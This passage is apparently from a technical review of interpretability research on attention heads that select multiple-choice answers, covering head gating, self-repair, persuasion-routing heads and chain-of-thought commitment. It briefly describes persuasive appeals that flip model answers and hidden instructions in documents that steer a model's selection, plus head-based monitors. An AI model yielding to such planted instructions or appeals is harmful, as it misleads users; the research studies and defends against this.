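| Replace it in a run that answers C with its output from one that answers A | The answer C depends on it there | Whether the result holds when the margin is larger |
| Copy it into a different question, with controls | It carries content that works in another context | How the model produced that content |

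### Learning a gate for every head at once

Testing heads one at a time ignores combinations, and there are far too many combinations to test them all. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead multiply the output of each head by a gate between 0 and 1 and train all the gates together. The model's own weights stay fixed. A gate of 1 leaves the head alone and a gate of 0 removes it. The training minimises

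$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) - \lambda \sum_{h} \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term rewards gates that make the correct text $y$ more likely. On its own it would leave the gate of a useless head wherever it happened to be, since moving it changes nothing. The second term gives every gate a slight push, towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. ($\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, with its extremes cut off. This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the dose above.)

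Nam and colleagues first train the gates without a push, then continue training from the result twice, once with a push towards 1 and once with a push towards 0. Let $G^+$ and $G^-$ be a head's gate values after these two runs, respectively. A facilitating head stays on in both runs, so its facilitation score is $G^-$. An interfering head stays off in both, so its interference score is $1 - G^+$. An irrelevant head's gate moves with the push, so its irrelevance score is $G^+(1 - G^-)$. For example, a head with $G^+ = 0.97$ and $G^- = 0.04$ has an irrelevance score of 0.93.

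They applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, with ten training runs for each model and task. In the table, a head counts as facilitating or irrelevant if that score is at least 0.5. The ranges cover the four models.

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
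| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

The last two columns show that on syntax, about 70% of heads were facilitating in some run, but hardly any were in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each able to do the task. Suppose heads A and B can both supply the answer. The push towards 0 can switch off either one but not both, and which one stays on is random, so each head looks essential in some runs and irrelevant in others. Removing one head at a time would find neither, because the other would still supply the answer.

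The labels predicted the effect of switching heads off. With the $G^+$ gates as the starting point, switching off facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, switching off interfering heads made it more likely, and switching off irrelevant heads made almost no difference. Heads that earlier patching methods had identified in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also had higher facilitation scores than other heads.

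A facilitating head is not necessarily a decision head. The training rewards the whole correct text, so a head that only makes the model reply with a letter would also count as facilitating. The gate also acts at every position, and setting it to 0 is a zero ablation, with the problems described above. Nam and colleagues offer a contrastive version that trains the gates to preserve one form of a task and destroy another, which they used to separate learning a task from examples from following a written instruction. In one test, on forming plurals, a task left out of the training, the gates cut accuracy from 98% to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples. The reverse gates separated the two much less cleanly, cutting accuracy to 0% with examples and to 21% with instructions. A similar contrast between choosing an option and just naming a letter might isolate heads involved in the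 choice, though Nam and colleagues did not try that.

### Why removing an important head can cost little

Take a prompt where C leads A by 3.0 logits and one head contributes 2.0 of them directly. A researcher zeroes the head, and the margin falls by only 0.6. The missing 1.4 comes from later heads, whose contributions change in response:

| Component | Ordinary run | Head removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
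| The head under test | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| A later head that suppresses the leading answer | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| A backup head | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Everything else | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Margin of C over A | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 |

The figure of 0.6 correctly measures what the model loses without the head, but the head supplies more than three times as much in an ordinary run.

If the researcher removes the head but holds the two later heads at their ordinary outputs, the margin falls by the full 2.0. Removing the head and its backup together lowers the margin by 1.5, if nothing else changes. Removing only the head lowers it by about 0.6, and removing only the backup lowers it by about 0.3, for a total of 0.9. A joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects is a sign that the heads can compensate for each other's removal.

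In 2023, Wang and colleagues met this problem while tracing how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In this indirect-object circuit, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, "backup name movers" contributed more, and "negative name movers", which lower the name's logit, lowered it less. The same year, McGrath and colleagues found that whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model compensated for one another, which they called the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues explained one negative head as copy suppression, meaning that it lowers the logit of whichever token the model is currently predicting, if that token appeared earlier in the text. The head therefore has less to suppress when an earlier head stops promoting the token.

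In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda attributed part of the compensation to the final normalisation and part to a few neurons in late MLPs. Removing a head can make the final vector shorter, and the model then divides by a smaller scaling factor, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If the scaling factor fell by 10%, the margin in the example would rise from 2.4 to about 2.7. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair too noisy to have a single explanation.

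More recent work has measured the parts separately. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same name task and split the loss as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$H$ is the fall in the margin, $D$ the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose, $R$ the relief from weaker suppression, $B$ the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ the effect of normalisation. The worked example gives 0.6 = 2.0 − 0.8 − 0.6 − 0. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed the ten strongest name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, the other components compensated for 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the backup response for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

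In Pythia-410M, a small open model, damaging heads instead of removing them produced a pattern close to the worked example. Storing the weights of ten heads at very low precision reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

Repair differed greatly between the small and large Pythia models. For a direct loss of 0.5 logits, repair in Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, so the margin ended slightly higher than before the damage. In Pythia-12B, a loss of 0.38 remained after repair. Most of the repair in the small model came from weaker suppression, and the large model already had little suppression before the damage. A head with a small removal effect in a small model might therefore matter more in a larger one. These results may not extend to current large models or to multiple-choice questions, because they come from one family of templates for a simple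 copying task and the largest model had 12 billion parameters.

A small net response can also hide strong individual ones. In one experiment on the 12B model, the responses of the remaining heads added up to 0.07 logits, but when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of the responding heads at their ordinary outputs, the loss grew by 0.30. Opposing responses may cancel in the sum, a possibility they leave for future work. In the 2.8B model, holding both the backup and the suppressing heads fixed raised the loss to 1.77, twice the 0.89 that the removed heads had contributed directly. The arithmetic of the worked example therefore does not always hold, and a head's importance can exceed its direct contribution.

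The word "backup" suggests that a head waits until something fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent backup is a fixed relationship that was there all along. In their account, a later component's contribution is roughly

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose applied to the earlier component. Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is −0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.6. The component's contribution is −0.8 in the ordinary run, −0.2 when the earlier signal is neutral and +0.4 when it is reversed. Measured by mean ablation, it seems to repair 0.6, and measured by a swap, it seems to repair 1.2. Its response to the signal is the same in both cases.

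The researchers tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later components, 68 responded clearly to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the earlier signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two more, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The fit holds only between the original activity and its full reversal, and the researchers chose components whose effects on words were easy to read. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven opposed the name movers' signal in the ordinary run. This is good evidence against a special emergency response in those seven heads, but the question remains open for the other three.

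Layers may also routinely oppose each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. Removing a head from such a model therefore probably also removes some of the opposition to it. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads that researchers first found there.

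Later layers can enlarge an effect as well as reduce it. In Huang and Liu's example, head 26 and the other 31 heads in its layer had almost the same immediate effect on the margin, about 0.02. By the end of the network, the effect had grown to 0.153 for head 26 and 0.034 for the others. Holding the MLP outputs of the last two layers fixed nearly eliminated this difference. Neither the direct nor the total effect is enough on its own, and a large gap between them is a reason to examine the later layers. Later layers may have reduced the effects in Chinchilla, where the heads with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

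### A checklist for a causal claim

1. Compare the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* replaces each selected head with a random one from its own layer, which controls for depth. One random set is not enough, because a useless selection would beat it half the time. Beating 19 sets by luck has a chance of one in 20. The random patches should also change the heads' outputs by a similar amount. Huang and Liu's control head had almost no effect, but its output changed only 4.4% as much as that of head 26, so it was a weak control.

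2. Try a source prompt that should not work. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* copies the same heads from a prompt that has the same rule but different tokens. If the answer still recovers, the heads carry something more general than the particular answer. For the planet question, a source prompt with a different question but the same correct letter would show whether a head carries the letter or the planet.

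3. Choose the heads on one set of prompts and measure them on another. The strongest of 1,024 heads owes part of its score to luck. When Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of holding responding heads fixed, they selected the heads and set the amount of damage on 1,000 prompts, then took the measurements on 2,000 new ones. Their comparison of model sizes at a direct loss of 0.5 logits used only the first 1,000.

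4. Patch the heads jointly as well as singly, in both directions. Report the margin alongside the number of changed answers. If removing several heads together costs much more than the separate removals suggest, hold the later heads at their ordinary outputs and repeat the test.

5. Repeat the test in a second prompt format, and run the full model on it too. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added a sentence to the indirect-object prompt so that both names appeared twice. The known circuit should have failed, because it works by finding the repeated name. Instead, it favoured the correct name by 2.72 with everything outside it mean-ablated, compared with 2.12 for the intact model. The ablation had cut off the signals that would have marked the correct name as repeated, so the circuit could detect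 only the wrong name as a repeat. On the original format, where the circuit scored 3.12 and the full model 3.48, nothing had looked amiss.

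## What the selected heads do

An intervention can show that an answer depends on a head, but not whether the head selects the answer or passes on one selected in earlier layers. Researchers distinguish these cases by examining where the head attends, what it writes when it attends there, and what moves its attention from one option to another. The third matters most because the first two usually look the same in both cases.

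Suppose a head at the answer position attends to the third option of the planet question and copies its letter to the output. Its query may already contain something like "third option", in which case the choice was made before the head ran and the head only copies the letter. Alternatively, the query may be the same whatever the answer, and earlier layers may have left a score on each option, high for Mercury and low for the others. The head then compares the scores through its softmax, which gives most of the attention to the option with the highest score. Or the query may summarise the question and each key an option, so that the head itself matches "closest to the Sun" with Mercury.

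In all these cases the head attends to option C and writes C. Patching the query and the keys separately helps to tell the cases apart. Swapping Venus and Mercury leaves the question unchanged, so if the query from the swapped prompt is enough to move the head's attention to A, the answer position already contained the choice. If the keys move the attention, the result is ambiguous, because the swap moves the content of the options as well as any score on them. A pair of prompts with the same options but different text before them avoids this problem. If the keys still differ between the two prompts, earlier layers have written something about the context onto the options.

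### Correct letter heads in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the 32 heads on their Chinchilla shortlist by where they attend. They weighted the attention at each position by the length of that position's value vector, so that tokens from which a head takes little count for less. Besides correct letter heads, they found heads that attend to all four labels about equally, heads that mostly attend to one fixed letter, and late heads that attend to the last few tokens of the prompt and may amplify an answer already present. The boundaries between these groups are not sharp.

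Attention in these models only runs backwards, and the label C comes before the word "Mercury", so the vector at C can't contain anything about the option it labels. It can contain information about the options before it, so a head could in principle find D by elimination. The signal that singles out the correct label must therefore come mainly from the query.

To find this signal, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average over many prompts and a remainder:

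$$q \cdot k_j = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \delta q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \delta k_j + \delta q \cdot \delta k_j$$

Here $k_j$ is the key at label $j$. The first two terms are the same for every label, so they can't favour one over another. The third could, but only the last term depended noticeably on which answer was correct. The averages probably help the head find labels among the other tokens.

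They then used 1,024 prompts to find the directions in which the remainders vary most. Three directions captured roughly 65–80% of the variation in queries and keys, and three captured 80–90% of the variation in values. Patching the heads' attention using only the three query and key directions had the same effect as using the full vectors. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys of the four labels formed tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the cluster of the correct letter. Finding three directions isn't surprising, since four equally distant points need exactly three dimensions. The queries were much more spread out than the keys, which Lieberum and colleagues suggest may reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer.

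A query that points to the third cluster could represent "the letter C" or "the third item in a list". To find out which, the researchers changed the prompts and patched the heads' attention again. Replacing the line breaks with other separators or dropping the introductory sentence made no significant difference. When the labels were random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct label). The directions therefore seem to represent partly position in a list and partly something specific to A, B, C and D.

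With random letters, queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, which may explain why the recovery was partial. The attention score is a product of the two, so if each shrinks to 60% of its length, the score shrinks to 36%. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly at the task, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. Informal checks suggested that they barely attended to the numbers. So the position code may not work for lists in general, though the researchers also had to change the prompt's wording for this test.

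The heads raise the logit of the label they attend to. They use information about the label's identity that MLPs add at the label tokens, mostly after layer 15. These MLPs do the same thing whichever answer is correct. The value directions found for A to D didn't work for other labels, as expected if the directions encode the letters themselves.

Correct letter heads therefore copy a choice that reaches them through the query. Path patching traced this query to the group of earlier heads that includes L24 H18. Lieberum and colleagues call three of these heads, L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20, "content gatherers". They attend from the answer position to the last tokens of the correct option's text, but sometimes split their attention between two options, as if the answer were not yet fixed. The other three heads attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt and may strengthen the gatherers'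 output.

L24 H18 attends more to the correct option than to the others, but the study doesn't establish why. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the head's query might contain a compressed version of the question, which the head compares with the content of each option. If so, the choice takes place in L24 H18 and its neighbours.

### How persuasion moves a model's answer

In their study of persuasion, Sun and colleagues found heads that attend to the line break at the end of an option, so these heads resemble content gatherers more than correct letter heads. The study also traces what steers the heads, which the Chinchilla work did not do.

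The main experiment used 489 factual questions, each with nine short appeals for one particular wrong answer. Some appeals used logic, some claimed authority and some played on emotion. The two prompts in each pair had the same question and options, but one had an appeal before the options and the other had a neutral sentence there. A system message told the model to put factual accuracy above agreeing with the user. Llama-3 8B answered 62% of the questions correctly with the neutral sentence, and an appeal then led it to a wrong answer in 47% of cases.

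For patching, Sun and colleagues kept only the 131 questions that all four models answered correctly, and the appeals that moved the model to the intended wrong answer. The leading option also had to be at least 10 percentage points ahead in both prompts. This left 277 of 1,179 pairs for Llama and 142 for Gemma-3 12B. The experiment therefore locates what changes when persuasion succeeds. Like any swap, it misses heads that support the right answer equally in both runs, and its scores can't explain why the model resisted the other appeals.

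In three of the models, one head had a clearly larger effect than the others. In Llama, copying the output of L17H24 from the neutral run into the persuaded run raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.3 points, compared with 12.0 for the next head. (Layer numbering starts at zero, so L17 is the eighteenth layer.) Sun and colleagues then copied only the head's attention weights and left the values as they were in the persuaded run.

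| Head | Gain from full output (points) | Gain from attention alone (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, L17H24 | 47.3 | 42.1 | 89% |
| Gemma-3 12B, L29H11 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 87% |
| OLMo-2 7B, L18H19 | 36.4 | 27.1 | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B, L24H29 | 28.4 | 19.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B, L24H31 | 36.1 | 28.2 | 78% |

In Llama and Gemma, nearly all of the gain comes from where the head attends. In OLMo and Qwen, attention accounts for less of the gain, so the appeal probably also changes the content at the options, and "rerouting" describes these two models less completely.

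Qwen has two such heads in the same layer. In a separate run, patching them singly gained 28.0 and 36.0 points, and patching them together gained 79.7, well above the sum of 64.0. The extra gain could come from each head compensating for the other, or from the softmax alone. Each head raised the correct answer's logit by 7 to 8 on average. Suppose the correct answer's logit trails its rival's by 12 and each head adds 7. Patching one head leaves it 5 behind, with a probability below 1%, while patching both puts it 2 ahead, with a probability of 88%. The joint effect on the logit margin would show whether the heads interact, but the joint gain is reported in probabilities.

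### Four corners and one routing direction

To find out what L17H24 writes, Sun and colleagues collected its outputs over many prompts and looked for the directions in which they varied most. Three directions accounted for 84.5% of the variation, and the fourth added only 1.9%. In these three dimensions, the outputs formed four clusters, one per option, again roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron. The output moved from the correct option's corner to the corner of the appeal's target when an appeal succeeded, and stayed at the correct option's corner when it failed.

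The three directions also have a causal effect. In Llama, restoring only the part of the output that lies along them raised the probability by 50.4 points, slightly more than restoring the full output in the same run (47.4). Restoring the rest of the output lowered it by 0.4 points. In all four models, restoring the three-dimensional part did about as well as restoring the full output, or better.

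In the residual stream just before L17H24, these directions barely separated the options. The answer position may still have contained the choice, because the researchers picked the directions to fit the head's own output, and an earlier component may have written the choice in other directions. The way the head's attention works is better evidence of whether the choice was already there.

The tokens at the end of each option already carry a code for that option's identity before the head reads them, in the directions that the head can pass on. In Llama, the output-value matrix maps each option's code to the matching corner with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The head therefore copies whichever option it attends to. To describe how its attention settles on one, Sun and colleagues approximated the attention score of position $j$ with a single direction on each side:

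$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q \cdot r_T)\; g\; (u_k \cdot r_j)$$

Here $r_T$ and $r_j$ are the residual streams at the answer position and at position $j$, $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed directions, and $g$ is a constant. The formula leaves out position encoding. Only the last factor differs between the options. The first factor was positive on every test prompt, so it affects how sharply the head focuses but not which option gets the most attention. If the first two factors multiply to 4, an option with a value of 1.5 on $u_k$ gets about 7.4 times as much attention as one with a value of 1.0.

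In this approximation, the head selects the option with the highest value on $u_k$, which the researchers call the "option-routing feature", and the answer position doesn't affect which option that is. On new prompts, the token that the approximation ranked first received less attention than the token that actually received the most, by an average of only 0.6 points in Llama but 6.8 points in Gemma.

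To test whether the feature affects the choice, they removed it from the keys of all tokens and then added it at the end of one option, at eight times its usual standard deviation. Each option served as the target in turn, so a model unaffected by the edit would choose the target 25% of the time. Llama chose it only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemma, 88% for OLMo and 90% for Qwen, where they edited both heads. Random directions had almost no effect. Eight standard deviations is far outside the normal range, so the result shows that the feature can control the choice but is weaker evidence of how much it does so in an ordinary prompt.

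The feature changes because earlier heads read the appeal. To trace these heads, the researchers replaced the name of the promoted answer with a neutral phrase, so that "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator", and left the options unchanged. They then copied the outputs of eight earlier heads at the option tokens from the original version to the neutral one, which moved Llama 72% of the way back to its persuaded behaviour. In Gemma, the same step covered only 12% of the gap, though copying in the opposite direction covered 63%. Holding the decision heads' attention fixed removed much of the effect of patching earlier layers, so at least part of those layers' influence runs through that attention.

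These heads don't depend on matching a name in the appeal with the same name among the options. When the appeals used descriptions instead ("the Father of History" for Herodotus), their success rate fell from 47% to 34% in Llama and from 54% to 27% in Qwen, but the same heads still had the largest effects when the appeals succeeded.

Sun and colleagues conclude that decision heads route an answer and don't reason about it, which is consistent with what the heads write. But if the feature leaves four separate scores on the options, the softmax in L17H24 may be the first place where the model compares them. In that case, the head helps select the answer, even though it doesn't evaluate the evidence.

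### When the options come before the question

A score on each option can only reflect what comes before it in the prompt. If the options come before the question, the tokens of "(C) Mercury" can't contain a score for closeness to the Sun, because the model computed them without access to the question. The same problem arises even when the question comes first, as it usually does, if the answer depends on later options. If the question asks for the odd one out and option A is "cat", the right score for A depends on whether the other options are animals or vegetables.

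Models can still answer many questions in the reversed order. In three pairings of a Llama 3 model with a question type (easy science, vocabulary, and picking out a given word), the models reached at least 90% accuracy in either order. In each pairing, the heads that supplied 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer were nearly the same in both orders, and the strongest heads had the same ranking.

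This shows that a score on the options isn't the only way to answer multiple-choice questions. It's weaker evidence that models don't use such scores when the question comes first. The lists are based on direct effects, and correct letter heads would work the same way however the choice reached their query. So a head like L24 H18 in Chinchilla could select an option in a different way and barely change the list.

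In all their prompts, Sun and colleagues put the question before the options, the order in which a routing feature can work. If the options came first, L17H24 might match a query about the question with keys about the options, or another head might take over. Patching L17H24's query and keys separately in both orders would distinguish these possibilities. The experiment by Wong and colleagues fits either account, because they read the winning option's position at the line break after the last option, by which point the model had processed the question and all the options.

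### Heads in the viewpoint puzzles

In the spatial study by Yang and colleagues, the evidence that heads have different roles comes mostly from where they attend. The two "answer decision heads", 23.11 and 26.14, attend to the object that Qwen2.5-VL-7B then names, but heads that copy an object picked earlier would do the same.

Yang and colleagues trained probes to predict which way the viewer faces after each turn. In the vision-language models, the probes' accuracy rose through roughly the first 20 layers and fell in the later ones, which contain most of the influential heads. They interpret the fall as a shift from tracking the viewer's orientation to choosing an answer. They suggest that the heads fail to connect the orientation with the object seen in that direction, which would explain the low accuracy on the puzzles.

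Under that explanation, an "answer decision head" often attends to the wrong object and copies it accurately. Its accuracy would depend on the signal that determines where it attends, which neither the attention patterns nor the probes identify. A direct test would be to patch in head 23.11's query from a puzzle with a different last turn while keeping its keys fixed.

The role of head 27.14, which attends to the word "unknown", is also ambiguous. Yang and colleagues describe it as a sign of caution that training may have instilled. But "unknown" is the correct answer whenever the viewer ends up facing a direction for which the text describes no object. The head could help recognise those cases, and a lower share of "unknown" answers after its removal fits either explanation.

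### Choosing among thousands of codes

A head that works by position in a list of four options might be useless for a larger set. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied a task with 5,651 possible answers. Qwen3-14B received a hospital discharge summary and a list of diagnosis codes, reasoned in writing, and named the codes that applied. The model writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so each choice is again a choice of one token. The first letter selects a broad clinical area (a "chapter"), and later characters narrow it down. Saha Roy separately considered the characters where a code departs from a similar one mentioned earlier in the reasoning, such as the 9 in N18.9 after N18.1.

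Some heads will rank highest even where the model isn't making a choice. When the procedure scored all 1,600 heads against a random letter at random positions in ordinary prose, it still flagged 309 as helpful. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect at such positions from its effect at the real choices, and took the eight heads with the largest difference for each kind of choice. He mean-ablated these heads to test whether they were necessary. To test whether they were sufficient, he copied their outputs into another patient's summary at a point where the model had written a different character.

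| Choice | Margin lost when the top eight heads are removed | Original margin restored in another patient's summary |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | 62% | 67% |
| Later characters | 78% | 48% |
| Character that separates similar codes | 63% | 69% |

Eight randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either measure. The selected heads evidently carry the model's choices, but those choices were often poor. The overall score against the correct codes (micro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.168.

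Saha Roy also tested which positions the heads take information from, which the spatial study did not do. Heads L26H36 and L28H21 attend to the part of the list that contains the chosen chapter. Head L30H11 puts 33% of its attention on earlier mentions of the similar code, compared with 2% for random heads. Blocking a head's attention to those positions removed 70% of L28H21's effect and all of L30H11's. Blocking attention to matched positions elsewhere removed none of the effect.

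L30H11 needs to read the part of the reasoning that contains the earlier code, but it has not been shown to compare the two codes. When Saha Roy replaced the earlier code in the reasoning, the margin fell, with no detectable difference between using a filler and using another code.

Other heads look more like copiers. L39H38, in the last layer, attends mostly to the reasoning that the model has just written, which may already contain the choice. For 36% of the first letters, the model could name the right chapter during the reasoning that led up to the code, typically 7 tokens before it wrote the letter. A different set of heads, mostly in layers 12 to 23, mattered at that stage. Removing the top 16 of them at that stage considerably reduced the margin of a forced answer, but reduced the margin of the letter that the model eventually wrote by only 23% as much. These heads help make the chapter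 available early, and the later heads still affect whether the model writes it.

### Whether the same heads recur across tasks

A head that serves only one task should be named for that task, and a monitor built on it would miss choices made in other tasks. Most of the evidence on whether heads are this specific comes from repeating a search in the same model.

Lieberum and colleagues repeated their analysis on an artificial task that asked which option contained a given word. Chinchilla used largely the same heads, in the same roles, as on exam questions. This supports a common mechanism for finding the letter, but both tasks had four options labelled A to D, and the random-letter results show how much the labels matter.

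In one test that changed the task more, Sun and colleagues had the model select the best of four web documents for a search query, with a hidden instruction in one document to choose that one. L17H24 and L18H19 again had the largest effects in Llama and OLMo, while L29H11 had the second-largest in Gemma. Adjusting the decision heads to protect the models against hidden instructions also changed their ordinary choices, and they kept only 68% to 82% of their original selections on documents without an instruction. The heads therefore probably help select documents even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model.

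A test without persuasion is more informative. It used BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Each question has a short text that leaves the answer open and a longer version that settles it, so the correct answer changes from "cannot be determined" to one of two people. Sun and colleagues copied each head's output from the longer version into the shorter one, using 500 pairs per model.

| Head | Rank under persuasion | Rank on BBQ | BBQ answers changed |
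|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, L17H24 | 1 | 1 | 44.6% |
| Gemma-3 12B, L29H11 | 1 | 1 | 47.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B, L18H19 | 1 | 2 | 40.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B, L18H18 | 2 | 1 | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, L24H29 | 2 | 1 | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, L24H31 | 1 | 3 | 1.4% |

The heads are therefore not specific to persuasion. They also help change the answer when new evidence justifies it, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever their attention moved would flag those changes too. Qwen's heads had a large effect despite its low figures. L24H29 improved the margin of the correct person over "cannot be determined" from −22.8 to −11.5, but the old answer was still far ahead. As in the persuasion experiment, these pairs contain only cases where the model's answer changed, so the heads might matter less for answers that stay the same.

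In the coding task, L39H38 ranked first for all three kinds of choice, while most other leading heads were specific to one kind. When Saha Roy gave the model a shortlist of codes instead of the full list, 31 or 32 of the top 40 heads for each kind of choice stayed the same, but L39H38 dropped out of the top eight for the first letter. A second reasoning model, QwQ-32B, showed a similar pattern with different heads.

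The spatial, persuasion and coding studies used three different Qwen models, and head numbers can't be compared between models, so these results don't show whether the studies found the same kind of head. Running the viewpoint puzzles on Qwen3-4B and patching L24H29 and L24H31 would take little work and would show whether the heads that persuasion redirects also carry the choice of an object.

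## When the answer follows written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Heads at the answer position can then also draw on this text. Once the model has written "so the answer is (C)", a head can copy the letter from that sentence. Such a head still fits the definition of a decision head, because its output affects which answer the model gives. But the model chose the answer at an earlier token, which a search confined to the answer position will miss.

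Suppose the model answers the planet question immediately, and a late head adds 2.0 to the margin of C over A. The head attends to the label of the third option and copies it. In a second run, the model first writes "Mercury orbits closest to the Sun, so the answer is (C)." The head again adds 2.0 at the answer position, but now it attends to the C in that sentence. Direct attribution gives the head the same score in both runs, and replacing its output with its output from a run that ended in A lowers the margin in both.

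Changing the written letter to A separates the two cases. In the second run, the head adds 2.0 to A, although Mercury is still the third option. It can do this without any information about planets. An induction head could produce the same result by finding an earlier stretch of text like the current one and copying the token that came next.

### How closely answers follow the text

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested whether answers follow the written reasoning or the image in models that take both images and text. The questions included which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Zhang kept a model's written reasoning, removed its concluding sentence, and swapped the image for a matching one in which the other shape was in front. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the image, the swap moved the answers of seven open models by only 2 to 9 points. When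 the models answered without reasoning, it moved them by 3 to 77 points. Three of the seven scored 13 or less even without reasoning, so the comparison is informative mainly for the other four.

The answers followed the text even without its conclusion, because earlier sentences stated which shape was in front. But the model did not always simply copy its answer from the text. In 24% of the cases where reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model wrote a true relation and then picked the wrong option, mostly when the question reversed the relation, for example by asking what is behind when the text said what is in front.

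Models do not always follow what they have written, either. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon went with the new image when it contradicted their own correct reasoning. At least the first two reasoned further before answering.

Experiments that change only the text give mixed results. When *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the reasoning with ellipses, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Reasoning that supported the opposite answer often changed the model's answer. A model may therefore have an answer before it writes anything and still change it if the reasoning supports another. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) removed every sentence that declared the answer, and most of the accuracy gain from reasoning remained. A head that attends to the reasoning may therefore be using evidence from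 it, not just copying the answer letter.

### Heads with a stable preference

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Where CoT Reasoning Commits*, looked for commitment in individual heads while the model was still reasoning. At every token, they scored what each head adds directly to the option letters, much as direct attribution does, and turned the scores into probabilities $p_k$ with a softmax. The entropy of these probabilities is

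$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With four options, the entropy runs from 0, when one option has all the probability, to about 1.39, when all four are equal. "Steadfast" heads have low entropy through most of the text, and "wavering" heads have high entropy. The researchers rescaled the entropies within each text to run from 0 to 1. A head counted as steadfast on a question if its rescaled entropy was below 0.05 for at least 60% of the tokens, including ten in a row, and averaged at most 0.25. The researchers ranked the heads by the number of questions, out of 40, on which each head met the criteria, and took the top 30 of each kind.

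The researchers then fine-tuned only those 30 heads. They used Llama-2 7B Chat and Qwen3-8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions: a mixed collection, algebra problems with five options (AQUA-RAT), and school science questions (ARC). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Heads trained | Llama, mixed | Llama, algebra | Llama, science | Qwen, mixed | Qwen, algebra | Qwen, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
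| None | 54.2 | 20.4 | 44.0 | 79.3 | 53.1 | 71.0 |
| 30 steadfast | 65.9 | 24.4 | 48.0 | 82.2 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| 30 random | 66.4 | 22.9 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 59.9 | 79.3 |
| 30 wavering | 69.6 | 25.9 | 59.0 | 84.9 | 61.2 | 80.0 |
| Whole model | 70.9 | 27.5 | 57.0 | 82.9 | 55.5 | 79.0 |

Training the wavering heads worked better than training either of the other two sets in every column, but in Qwen the advantage over random heads was only 0.4 to 1.3 points. Training the steadfast heads was clearly worse than training random ones only on science questions with Llama. Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude that wavering heads are the best to train and that steadfast heads signal the final decision. The Llama results support the first claim fairly well. They provide little evidence for the second, because fine-tuning shows what a head can learn, not whether the original model's answer depended on it.

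A head can have a stable preference without causing the answer. For example, it may copy a letter the model has already written. It may also favour B on every question and still count as stable, because entropy doesn't depend on which option leads. Some of Qwen's steadfast heads on the algebra problems are in the first layer, where heads have access only to the embeddings of single tokens. They can't have solved the problem, so their preference must come from something else.

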